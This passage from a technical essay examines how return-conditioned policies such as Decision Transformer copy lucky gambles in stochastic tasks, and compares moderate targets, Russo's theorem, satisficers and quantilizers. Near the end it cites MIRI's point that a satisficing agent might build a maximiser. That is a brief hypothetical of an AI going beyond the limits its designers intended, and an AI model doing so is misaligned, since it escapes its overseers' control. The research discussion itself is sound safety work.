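In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a seven-column grid, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Paster and colleagues set the agent against a program that plays perfectly, except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The agent moves first, so it can always force a win with perfect play, but this takes a long game. It can also stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope that the opponent fails to block. A column holds six pieces, which leaves room for only one such threat, and an agent that only stacks can win at most a fifth of its games. If it loses the rest, its average return is −0.6.

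Half of the data come from a nearly perfect player that makes occasional random moves, and the other half from a player that only stacks. The full dataset contains a million moves.

A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose each player contributes 50 games, the careful player wins all of its games and the stacking player wins 10. With a target of 1, an exactly fitted policy copies the 60 wins, so it starts stacking in a sixth of its games. It then keeps stacking, because the careful player never opened that way. Its average return is

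5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−0.6) ≈ 0.73

If the careful player sometimes lost, stacking would make up a larger share of the wins.

Paster and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning and with their own corrected method, ESPER, which gives the policy an estimated average return instead of the return of a single episode. They also replaced the transformer with a simpler network. The table lists the best average return each method reached, averaged over three training runs. The maximum is 1 in every task.

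| Task | Decision Transformer | Simpler return-conditioned network | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (but see below) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two conflicting results for Decision Transformer on Connect Four. Its table lists a return of 0.8, but its text puts the return at no more than 0.2, which it equates with winning 60 per cent of games. Without draws, a return of 0.8 would mean winning 90 per cent. The simpler network's return of 0.24 supports the lower figure, especially since the two networks score almost the same on the other tasks. The rough calculation above is closer to the higher figure, but it assumes a careful player that never loses. Decision Transformer scores higher than Conservative Q-Learning if 0.8 is correct, but far lower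 if the return is 0.2.

ESPER wins almost every game with the same policy network and the same data, so neither the network nor the data prevents good play. The most likely explanation for Decision Transformer's losses is that it still stacks in some games. It would then be retaining the gamble but not amplifying it, since stacking falls from half of the games to a sixth in the rough calculation. The evidence is indirect, because the published scores don't include how often the policy stacked.

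### Lucky wins in 2048

In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid and merges equal ones into larger ones. A new tile appears in a random place after each move. Paster and colleagues shortened the game so that it ends with a reward of 1 when the player makes a 128 tile, or 0 if the player runs out of moves first. Their 5 million recorded moves come from a mixture of a random player and a trained expert.

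This task wasn't designed to include a gamble, but the random player sometimes reaches 128 by luck, and its moves in those games get the same label as the expert's winning moves. Suppose the random player wins 30 per cent of its games, the expert wins 80 per cent, and they play equally often. The random player then accounts for 27 per cent of the wins. A policy with a target of 1 learns from all of these wins, including moves that had nothing to do with winning.

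Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of its games at best, against 81 per cent for ESPER. Users could set ESPER's win rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent by changing the target. The return-conditioned policy's results were about the same with 250,000 moves as with 5 million, while ESPER's returns moved closer to their targets as the data grew.

This is good evidence that the policy fails to separate skilled play from lucky play. It isn't evidence that the policy is risk-seeking, which can't be detected from the scores because every failed game earns 0, however the player lost.

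Two further results suggest that chance causes the gap. On nine datasets of simulated locomotion, where the environment is deterministic, ESPER no longer had a general advantage. It averaged 64.2 to Decision Transformer's 62.7, and Decision Transformer scored higher on five of the nine, though ESPER was far ahead on one, by 67.0 to 42.9. In the gambling task, Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER with different settings, and the versions whose labels contained more information about the chance outcomes earned lower returns.

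### Does more randomness mean a larger shortfall?

Yang and colleagues varied the amount of chance directly. In their simplest test, they took Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of a reliable action that the behaviour policy rarely takes, and replaced the example's 1 per cent with a probability p. The better action pays 1 with probability 1 − p, the worse action pays 1 with probability p, and the behaviour policy picks the better action with probability p. As in the original example, a policy with a target of 1 averages 0.5 for any p.

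| p | Average return in the data | Return-conditioned policy | Always the better action | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The values in the table follow from the formula. When Yang and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 samples for each p, return conditioning and imitating only the winning plays did both produce policies that were indifferent between the two actions every time. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, came close to the best possible average throughout. It conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future, and training removes information about chance from that summary.

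The shortfall is largest where outcomes are most predictable, because p also controls the quality of the data. At p = 0.1 the behaviour policy takes the better action only a tenth of the time, and at p = 0.5 there is no better action. So the test doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with 10,000 samples, ten times as many as before. Decision Transformer again fell short despite the extra data, as the formula predicts. Dichotomy of Control and their own method, which adds a learned estimate of expected returns, came close to the best average.

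The policy in this task fails to distinguish good choices from lucky ones, but it doesn't favour the gamble, because it never takes the worse action more often than the behaviour policy did.

Yang and colleagues used FrozenLake, a small grid game, to vary chance and data quality separately. The agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side. The researchers recorded an agent trained on the original game, where p is one third, with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. They collected 100 episodes for each setting and used the same p for recording and testing.

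With 30 per cent random actions, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control performed similarly, and both did better on less slippery ice. With 50 per cent, Dichotomy of Control did better than Decision Transformer at every level of slipperiness. With 70 per cent, Decision Transformer did little better than imitating all of the data, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

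Slippery ice makes the game harder for any method, so a score that drops as p falls isn't a sign that the policy copied lucky gambles. The gap between methods under the same conditions is more informative, and here it depended heavily on how bad the data were. That fits the formula, because lucky wins by a poor player do more harm when skilled wins are scarce. But we can't tell from these scores whether the policy took risky routes, because falling into a hole and wandering until time ran out both earn 0. Some of the shortfall may also be ordinary learning error, since a hundred recordings is a small dataset.

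### Noise in simulated robots

Yang and colleagues also added random noise to the motor commands of four simulated bodies: an arm that reaches for a point (Reacher), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a humanoid. The noise averaged zero, and its size rose and fell over time and grew over the first few hundred steps. For each body, they recorded 1,000 episodes from one policy trained without noise.

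Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer on these tasks, and its advantage was clearer on the harder ones, such as HalfCheetah and the humanoid. A third method also generally beat Decision Transformer, though it could fail on Reacher if its main setting was wrong. Like Dichotomy of Control, this method uses a learned summary of the future, but it doesn't specifically remove chance from that summary.

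These low scores don't show whether the agents copied lucky gambles. The noise disturbed whatever action the agent chose, and nobody identified a risky action that sometimes paid off. When a single policy produced all the recordings for a task, the differences in return between its episodes must also come mostly from motor noise, the starting position and the policy's own random choices, rather than from skill. The average return doesn't distinguish a humanoid that walks slowly from one that runs well and then falls over.

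In a maze task called AntMaze, the noise affected the score and not the movement. A four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching a goal. Each reward had a 10 per cent chance of receiving random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That sounds minor, but an episode can last 1,000 steps, and over that many steps the noise in the total has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1²) = 1

The noise in the return can be as large as the reward for reaching the goal. An episode that lasts 1,000 steps and never reaches the goal would have a return above 1 about one time in six. If a user asks for a return of 1, some of the matching recordings are failures with lucky scores. No action makes this luck more likely, so the test is about separating skill from luck, not about gambling.

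### Risky manoeuvres in traffic

Driving differs from these games because a crash is far worse than an ordinary failure. In an invented example, a car can follow the vehicle ahead closely or keep a safe distance. Keeping a safe distance always earns 8. Following closely earns 10 unless the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens in 20 per cent of trips and causes a crash with a return of −100. The recorded drivers follow closely on half their trips, so they crash in 10 per cent of all trips.

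With a target of 10, a return-conditioned policy always follows closely. It crashes in 20 per cent of trips, twice the rate in the data, and its average return is −12. The average alone doesn't show that four trips out of five went perfectly and the other ended in a crash.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated driving in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a model that predicts its own actions and the behaviour of its surroundings as one sequence can't separate which of the two produced a good return, so it acts as if the traffic will cooperate. Yang and colleagues cite this work for identifying overly optimistic behaviour in Decision Transformer. This optimism is closer to a real preference for gambles than anything in 2048 or FrozenLake, because the action succeeds only if other road users do something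 the agent doesn't control.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) introduced UNREST for the same setting. Where the outcome depends heavily on other traffic, UNREST replaces the return of the whole episode with the return of a shorter stretch. The paper reports that it drove better than earlier methods in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's standard driving score combines the distance covered with penalties for collisions and other violations. A higher score is encouraging, but a slow, careful car could get the same score as a fast car that occasionally crashes. Collisions per trip and their severity would measure danger better.

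### When the luck is a weak opponent

In games between two players, a high return may mean only that the opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) addresses this by labeling the recordings with an estimate of the return the agent would get against the strongest opponent. It reports that, against powerful opponents, this method achieves better worst-case returns than earlier versions of Decision Transformer.

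Here the opponent changes between the recorded games and the test, whereas in the Connect Four test both opponents had the same weakness. Suppose an opening move earns 10 if the opponent blunders and −10 if not, while a solid opening always earns 3. If the recorded opponents blundered in 90 per cent of games, the risky opening averaged 8. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 10 and a method that estimates average returns will both choose the risky opening, and both will lose 10 points a game to an opponent that never blunders.

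A poor result against a stronger opponent therefore doesn't show that return conditioning in particular caused the failure. The risky opening was the best choice against the recorded opponents, and the policy couldn't have learned from the recordings that the next opponent would be stronger. In practice, the policy does prefer a gamble, because it relies on an outcome it can't bring about. But a fair test of return conditioning must also compare it with value-based methods trained on the same games.

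### Newer methods on mostly deterministic benchmarks

Recent papers often cite stochastic environments as a motivation but measure progress on tasks with little randomness. In *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (NeurIPS 2025), for example, Zheng, Shen and colleagues describe their method as particularly strong in stochastic scenarios. It uses learned estimates of expected return both to train the policy and to choose between candidate actions. Their main comparisons, however, use Atari games and D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated control tasks.

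The method averages 84.1 on nine sets of locomotion recordings, against 76.2 for Decision Transformer, and 127.4 on five Atari games, against 81.0. But these benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, so the gains may be unrelated to luck in the environment. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' method, which scored a total of 741.5 on those nine sets, against 699.2 for Decision Transformer. Only their two-action test measured how the method performs with random rewards.

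*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) tested several versions of Decision Transformer on D4RL tasks, with targets spaced 100 points apart and 30 episodes for each target. The returns often differed greatly from the targets. In HalfCheetah, changing the target barely changed the policy's return.

The standard HalfCheetah has none of the motor noise that Yang and colleagues added, so lucky gambles can't explain this mismatch. The networks made little use of the target. The same thing could happen in a stochastic test, so a gap between target and return isn't enough to identify gambling. Researchers would need to count the risky actions. In Connect Four, they could count the games in which the policy starts stacking pieces in the rightmost column.

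## Does commanding a moderate return stop the gambling?

A moderate target can stop a return-conditioned policy from taking gambles that end in a very high or very low return. It doesn't reliably stop gambles that often end in an ordinary return, and it can make them more common than in the recordings.

### Why lowering the target should help

Villaflor and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The second earns 6 or 4, for an average of 5. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time. They point out that a policy with a target of 10 always takes the first action, because the second never earned 10. With a target of 6 or 4, an exactly fitted policy would always take the second action and average 5, the best possible average.

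Very high returns usually require luck. An action with widely scattered results reaches them now and then even if its average is poor, while a steady action never does. Lowering the target to one the steady action often reaches removes this advantage. More recordings also match a lower target, which limits how much conditioning can amplify any one action's probability.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that an agent may imitate mediocre episodes if the target is too low, and may leave the range of its data if the target is too high. A cautious user could accept mediocrity in exchange for safety if it were the only drawback of a low target.

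### A guarantee when success is what the user wants

Russo's theorem gives this idea some mathematical support. Under the theorem, exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate, whatever the current state.

The size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates ÷ their average)²

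The standard deviation and the average weight each action by its probability under the behaviour policy. For Russo's two actions, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the average is 0.5, so the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. With a single decision, conditioning raises the success rate by exactly this proportion, from 0.5 to 0.50005. In a longer task, the proportional rise from each state is at least the action-influence at that state.

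Action-influence also equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy. This measure of distance is calculated by dividing each action's new probability by its old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the behaviour policy's choices. Russo concludes that conditioning on success is conservative, because the policy changes little when it gains little. A user can estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the old and new action probabilities at the states in the successful recordings.

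The theorem describes exact conditioning, which a trained network only approximates. In a stochastic environment, the approximation may be worst after bad luck, because few successful recordings show what to do then.

The theorem also requires success to match the user's objective. If the objective is the average return, Russo rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. An episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of counting as a success. A policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so conditioning on these labels never lowers the average return. Return-conditioned policies normally select episodes by the return itself, so the guarantee covers only the chance of hitting the target.

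### How a return threshold can help or hurt

A common shortcut is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo treats the threshold as a substitute for the true objective and gives a formula for its effect on a single decision:

gain from the threshold ÷ gain from true success = √(action-influence for the threshold ÷ action-influence for true success) × alignment

The gain is how much the true objective improves when only this decision changes and the behaviour policy makes all later ones. "True success" means success as the lottery labels define it. *Alignment* is the correlation, across actions, between an action's true value and its chance of exceeding the threshold.

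A threshold can therefore do better than true success if it separates the actions more sharply and alignment stays high. If alignment is negative, the policy gets worse, and sharper separation makes it even worse.

The method is therefore conservative only in a limited sense. In the earlier example, the gamble had a 1 per cent chance of earning 100, and the behaviour policy took it in only 1 per cent of episodes. The action-influence for a return of 100 is 99, and the policy goes from almost never gambling to always gambling. Its chance of earning 100 rises by the proportion that the theorem predicts, but its average return falls.

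Russo illustrates the trade-off with a single choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine are volatile, with returns that average 0.5 but mostly fall near 0 or 1. The other action averages 0.9, and its returns stay close to that value. The behaviour policy picks all 100 equally often. Russo finds that conditioning on a moderate-to-high return threshold improves the average return substantially more than conditioning on true success does. If the threshold is set too high, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the good one, and the conditioned policy becomes worse than the behaviour policy.

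The volatile actions differ somewhat in how extreme their returns are. If all 99 sat in the middle of Russo's range, one round of conditioning would give these results:

| What counts as success | Success rate of the good action | Success rate of each volatile action | Policy's share of the good action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1% | 0.504 |
| True success | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
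| Return above 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 produces 2.6 times the gain of true success. But the policy still picks the good action only 3 per cent of the time, because there are so many volatile actions that they account for most of the returns above 0.8.

A threshold of 0.8 is also high, since the recordings average 0.504. The example supports setting the threshold at about the return that the best action reliably gets. A lower threshold is safe here but leads to a lower return.

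### When a lower target means more gambling

Decision Transformer conditions on a return *equal* to the target, so an episode that earned more doesn't match. Lowering the target can therefore make such a policy gamble more.

In an invented task, the behaviour policy chooses a safe action and a risky one equally often. Both have normally distributed returns. The safe action averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all of its returns lie between 0.7 and 1.3. The risky action averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so its return is negative half the time and below −2 about one time in six.

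When returns can take any value, almost no recorded episode matches a target exactly, so the policy's choice of action depends on the share of safe and risky episodes that land very close to it. About 90 in 100,000 safe episodes have a return between 0.69 and 0.71, compared with about 375 in 100,000 risky ones. An exactly fitted policy with a target of 0.7 therefore takes the risky action 81 per cent of the time.

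The policy takes the risky action only about 4 per cent of the time when the target is 1, but 78 per cent of the time when the target is 1.3. Setting the target slightly too low is as harmful as setting it slightly too high. With a target of 0.7, which is less than the safe action almost always earns, the policy's average return is 0.19.

When the target is 0.5, the policy takes the risky action more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This target might seem the most natural moderate choice because it is the average return in the recordings.

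An action's share depends on how often its return matches the target, even when the target is moderate. A reliable action rarely earns anything except its usual return, so its reliability makes it less likely to be chosen when the target is different. In this task, the safe action is the more likely choice only for targets between about 0.75 and 1.25. If its standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.1, that range would shrink to about 0.97 to 1.03.

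A trained network would probably widen the range of good targets without removing the problem, because it generalises between neighbouring returns. If it blurred returns with a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, a policy with a target of 0.7 would gamble about 20 per cent of the time instead of 81. But with a target of 0.3, it would still gamble about 94 per cent of the time.

Commanding a moderate return worked in Villaflor and colleagues' two-action example because the gamble never returned anything between −10 and 10. The risky action here has no such gap, and its most common returns are moderate.

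The same reversal can occur when returns don't follow bell curves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which two of the agent's three opening actions always pay 8. The third leads to a second choice. Against the strongest opponent, that choice pays at most 5 in 90 per cent of games and at most 15 in the rest, so the third action averages 6 at best.

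An exactly fitted policy with a target of 15 starts with the third action, because no other action can lead to a return of 15. It makes the same choice with a target of 5, because the safe action always returns 8. Of the targets 5, 8 and 15, only 8 produces the safe choice.

In a longer episode, even a well-chosen target may not stay moderate, because early bad luck can leave a return-to-go that only gambles reached in the training data.

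### A rare catastrophe leaves no trace in the matching episodes

Some gambles earn the target return almost every time but very occasionally end in disaster. Conditioning on that return barely affects them, because the disasters are rare and never appear among the episodes that match the target.

Suppose a robot can inspect a machine before starting it or start it without inspecting. If it inspects, the return is 10 in 90 per cent of cases and 8 in the rest, when the inspection causes a delay. If it doesn't, the return is 10 in 99 per cent of cases, but in the remaining 1 per cent the machine breaks and the return is −1,000. The average return is 9.8 with inspection and −0.1 without. The behaviour policy inspects half the time.

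Of the 10,000 recordings, 9,450 earned 10, of which 4,500 were inspected runs and 4,950 were uninspected. None of the 50 accidents is among them. With a target of 10, an exactly fitted policy skips the inspection 52 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the behaviour policy did. Its average return is 4.61, compared with 4.85 for the behaviour policy.

Almost 95 per cent of the recordings reached this target, so it isn't extreme. The policy's chance of earning exactly 10 also rises from 94.5 to 94.7 per cent, as Russo's theorem guarantees. As in the gambling task, a larger loss wouldn't change the policy.

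A threshold helps only a little. If every return of at least 5 counts as a success, all 5,000 inspected runs and 4,950 of the uninspected ones succeed. The policy then skips the inspection 49.7 per cent of the time. Accidents reduce this share in proportion to how often they happen, regardless of the damage they do.

Repeating the process with fresh recordings from each new policy would eventually favour inspection, but slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of skipping by 0.99, so it takes 69 rounds to halve them from 1:1 to 1:2.

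Russo's lottery labels account for the size of the loss, but they hardly help either. After rescaling, −1,000 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, so inspected runs average 0.9998 and uninspected runs average 0.99. Conditioning on these labels raises the average return, as the theorem guarantees, but only from 4.85 to about 4.87. The policy changes too little, which is the failure Russo describes, and the robot still skips almost half of its inspections.

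One target, 8, does stop the gambling. Only inspected runs ever earned that return, so a policy given that target always inspects. This works only because inspections sometimes cause a delay that no uninspected run has. To choose 8 for this reason, the user would have to know in advance which return indicates careful behaviour.

### Exact returns and minimum returns

Some of these failures disappear if the user asks for a minimum return instead of an exact one. Filtered behaviour cloning already works this way. The table below gives the probability of the risky action in the bell-curve example under each kind of command.

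| Number in the command | Return equal to it | Return of at least that much |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 46% |
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 27% |
| 1 | 4% | 38% |
| 1.3 | 78% | 99.5% |

A low minimum doesn't make the policy gamble more often than the behaviour policy. If the safe action always meets the minimum, its hit rate is 1, and the risky action's can't be higher. As the minimum falls further, the risky action meets it more often too, and the policy approaches the behaviour policy, which gambles half the time. So the finding that a modest request can produce more gambling than the recordings contain depends on asking for an exact return, at least when a safe action reliably exceeds the request.

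The same contrast appears in Russo's 100-action task, again with all the volatile actions in the middle of his range. Asking for a return of at least 0.5 doubles the good action's share from 1 to 2 per cent. Asking for exactly 0.5 cuts it to about 0.002 per cent, because the good action almost never returns as little as 0.5.

A high minimum still favours gambles, and in the bell-curve example it favours them even more than a high exact target does. No minimum reduces the risky action's share below about 26 per cent in one round of conditioning, whereas an exact target of 1 reduces it to 4 per cent. A minimum also fails to solve the catastrophe problem, because selecting episodes above a cut-off leaves out disasters just as selecting episodes with an exact return does.

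### Experiments that varied the target

Chen et al. and Paster et al. tried a wide range of targets but plotted only the average return, which can hide rare disasters.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar come closer to measuring risk. They trained policies on 100,000 random plays of their game, varied the target, and tested each policy against the strongest opponent. At high targets, Decision Transformer earned less than their own method, which estimates each action's average result against that opponent. An earlier method that assumes a worst-case opponent but ignores chance also did worse, which they attribute to rare high payoffs. But their measure still averages over the game's chance events, so it could hide a few very bad games.

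A moderate target doesn't protect against a change of opponent either. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy hits its target if the opponent plays as opponents did in the matching recordings and luck was no more common in those recordings than usual. These conditions are the same for every target. A moderate return can also result from an opponent's mistakes, which a stronger opponent won't repeat.

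Villaflor and colleagues measured crashes directly. In their simplest test, a car follows another vehicle for ten seconds. The vehicle ahead is equally likely to brake hard at the last possible moment or to speed up, and the following car can't tell in advance which will happen. The following car earns a reward for the distance it covers and loses 100 if it crashes. The recordings come from controllers that range from cautious to aggressive, and the most aggressive ones sometimes crashed. The results are averages over three training runs, with 100 trials each.

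| Driver | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the recordings, no target | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the car crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked. With either lower target, it never crashed. This is good evidence that a moderate target can prevent dangerous gambles, though a car trained by plain imitation didn't crash either.

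The task also suits moderate targets unusually well. A car that crashes has covered at most about 70 metres, so its return is −30 or less. Aggressive driving therefore tends to earn either a very high return or a very low one, much like the gamble between 10 and −10. The target based on the best controller was about 79. Cautious driving could achieve that return, but aggressive driving probably seldom did.

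This moderate target also made the policy drive too cautiously when the vehicle ahead sped up, so it earned almost 10 points less than the controller whose average return was used as the target. The hand-tuned target was 86 per cent of the highest return in the data, and Villaflor and colleagues describe the best value as "quite arbitrary". They expect this value to be very hard to find in more complex settings without detailed knowledge of the test conditions.

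Two further tests used the CARLA driving simulator. In the first, the policies trained on routes in one town and drove in another. The car reached its destination without a crash, traffic violation or timeout in 92 per cent of trips with the highest target, and in 96 per cent with a tuned target of 60 per cent of the maximum. The standard deviations across the three training runs were 7.1 and 3.3 percentage points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance.

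The second test covered a wider range of manoeuvres, such as changing lanes on a motorway. The car had 1.7 collisions per kilometre with the highest target and 1.5 with a target half as high, but the standard deviations (1.9 and 0.8) were both larger than the difference. Both targets led to far fewer collisions than imitating all of the recordings without a target, which led to 4.6 per kilometre.

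Villaflor and colleagues picked each tuned target because it gave the best results, so these comparisons favour it. In CARLA they tried targets as low as 25 or 30 per cent of the highest return, but they published crash figures only for the highest target and the one that performed best. Those figures don't show whether crashes became more frequent again at low targets, as gambling does in the bell-curve example.

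## Would a satisficer or a quantilizer avoid these actions?

A satisficer or a quantilizer can avoid most of the gambles described so far if it judges actions by their expected returns, estimates those returns accurately and is selective enough. A satisficer that judges actions only by their chance of reaching a target return can gamble as badly as a return-conditioned policy, or worse.

### What a satisficer accepts

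The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't work out the best option. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes it as a search for an option that meets an *aspiration level*, without optimising. Simon was concerned with limited computing power, not with safety. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) argues that a model that doesn't optimise can keep more features of the real world and still reach good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

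Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes an agent that examines its options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. If the agent has trouble finding one, it lowers its aspiration level or looks for options it hadn't considered. One of Simon's examples is a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable and has to take or refuse each offer before the next one arrives.

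When outcomes depend on chance, "satisfactory" could mean several things. The 1955 paper requires every possible outcome of an action to be satisfactory. Simon's earlier draft of the same title (1953) also lists two looser rules. One requires an expected payoff of at least k, and the other allows a payoff below k only with some small probability.

These rules give different results on the gambling task, where the safe action always pays 1 and the two slot machines lose money on average. In the last row of the table, the allowed chance of missing the level is 50 per cent, much higher than Simon's "small" probability.

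| What the satisficer requires | Level 5 | Level 1 | Level −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible return meets the level | nothing | safe action | safe action |
| The expected return meets the level | nothing | safe action | safe action, second machine |
| The return meets the level at least half the time | first machine | all three | all three |

A satisficer that requires an expected return of 1 takes only the safe action. If it requires −3, it also accepts the second machine, which averages −2.5, and it may play that machine every time if it examines it first. If it requires 5, no action qualifies, so it has to lower its requirement or keep looking. But a return-conditioned policy with a target of 5 always plays the first machine, as does the lenient satisficer in the last row.

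A stricter limit on the chance of failure doesn't always help. In the machine-inspection task, 10 per cent of inspected runs earn less than 10 because of delays. Only 1 per cent of uninspected runs earn less than 10, but those end in accidents with a return of −1,000. A satisficer that allows at most a 5 per cent chance of earning less than 10 therefore always skips the inspection, whereas the return-conditioned policy with a target of 10 skipped it only 52 per cent of the time. A satisficer that requires an expected return of 9 always inspects, because the accidents bring the average return without inspection down to −0.1.

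A satisficer on expected return can also choose actions that exceed its required level. In the bell-curve task, the safe action returns 1 on average and the risky one returns 0. A satisficer that requires an expected return of 0.5 always takes the safe action, whereas a policy with an exact target of 0.5 almost always takes the risky one.

### What a quantilizer does

Satisficing doesn't rule out strange actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, points out that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a set level. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks a distribution of actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The distribution might weight each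 action by how likely a human is to take it.

To choose an action, a quantilizer with a fraction q does the following:

1. It sorts the actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list until the actions' combined probability under γ reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only part of that action's probability counts.
3. It samples from the selected part of the list in proportion to γ.

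If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. A quantilizer with q = 1 samples from γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

This procedure never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Since P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action,

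Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

In words, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ. The limit is ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent, and a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1 per cent. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is, so it could be a side effect that nobody thought to include in the utility function.

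Taylor also shows that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee limits each action's probability to γ(a)/q, so an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

For a single decision, the same limit applies to a return-conditioned policy, with q replaced by the fraction of recordings that earned the target. If a tenth of the recordings earned it, the policy's expected cost is also at most ten times that of the behaviour policy. The limit on cost therefore can't explain why a quantilizer would be safer on such a task, so the explanation has to be the ranking.

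### The same selectivity, different actions

In the gambling task, the behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time, and we also use it as the quantilizer's γ. With q = 1/2, the quantilizer includes all of the safe action's probability and half of the second machine's. It takes the safe action two thirds of the time and plays the second machine one third of the time, for an average return of −0.17. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 1, the return in half of the recordings, does the same.

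The quantilizer plays the second machine because the safe action's probability in the base distribution is less than q. A small enough q fixes this, but choosing a target return that was reached in fewer recordings makes the return-conditioned policy worse.

| Share selected | Return-conditioned policy | Average return | Quantilizer | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | target 1: safe action 2/3, second machine 1/3 | −0.17 | safe action 2/3, second machine 1/3 | −0.17 |
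| 1/6 | target 5: always the first machine | −5 | always the safe action | 1 |
| 1/6 | target −6: always the second machine | −2.5 | always the safe action | 1 |

Both agents start from the same distribution and select the same share of it. But the return-conditioned policy selects episodes by what they happened to earn, while the quantilizer selects actions by what they earn on average. The first machine's wins are the highest-earning episodes in the recordings, even though playing it has the lowest average return. Lowering q never reduces a quantilizer's expected return, but raising a return-conditioned policy's target can reduce its expected return.

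The quantilizer also accounts for the size of losses. If the second machine's bad outcome were −6,000, its average would be about −3,000 and it would drop to the bottom of the ranking. With q = 1/2, the quantilizer would then play the first machine a third of the time instead. In the inspection task, where the behaviour policy inspects half the time, the same q is small enough for the quantilizer to inspect every time.

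The two agents differ even more when one decision follows another. In the coin task, a policy with a target of 2 gambles in half of its episodes, even if the behaviour policy gambled in only 1 per cent. About half of the recordings earned 2, so a quantilizer with the same selectivity would choose from the top half of complete plans, each of which specifies a choice for either coin result. It would never gamble, because the plan that always plays safe has the highest expected return and is common enough to fill that half. Even if it ranked the plans differently, it would gamble in at most about 2 per cent of episodes, because selecting half of the plans can at most double the rate of gambling.

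A quantilizer that selects separately at each step loses some of this protection. Suppose an agent plays two games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and γ picks both numbers uniformly. A hidden harm occurs exactly when both numbers exceed 0.875, which happens in one of 64 pairs under γ. A quantilizer that selects from the top eighth of *pairs* causes the harm one time in eight, or eight times as often as γ. If it selects from the top eighth in each game separately, it causes the harm every time, or 64 times as often as γ. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers.

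### Building a quantilizer without copying the luck

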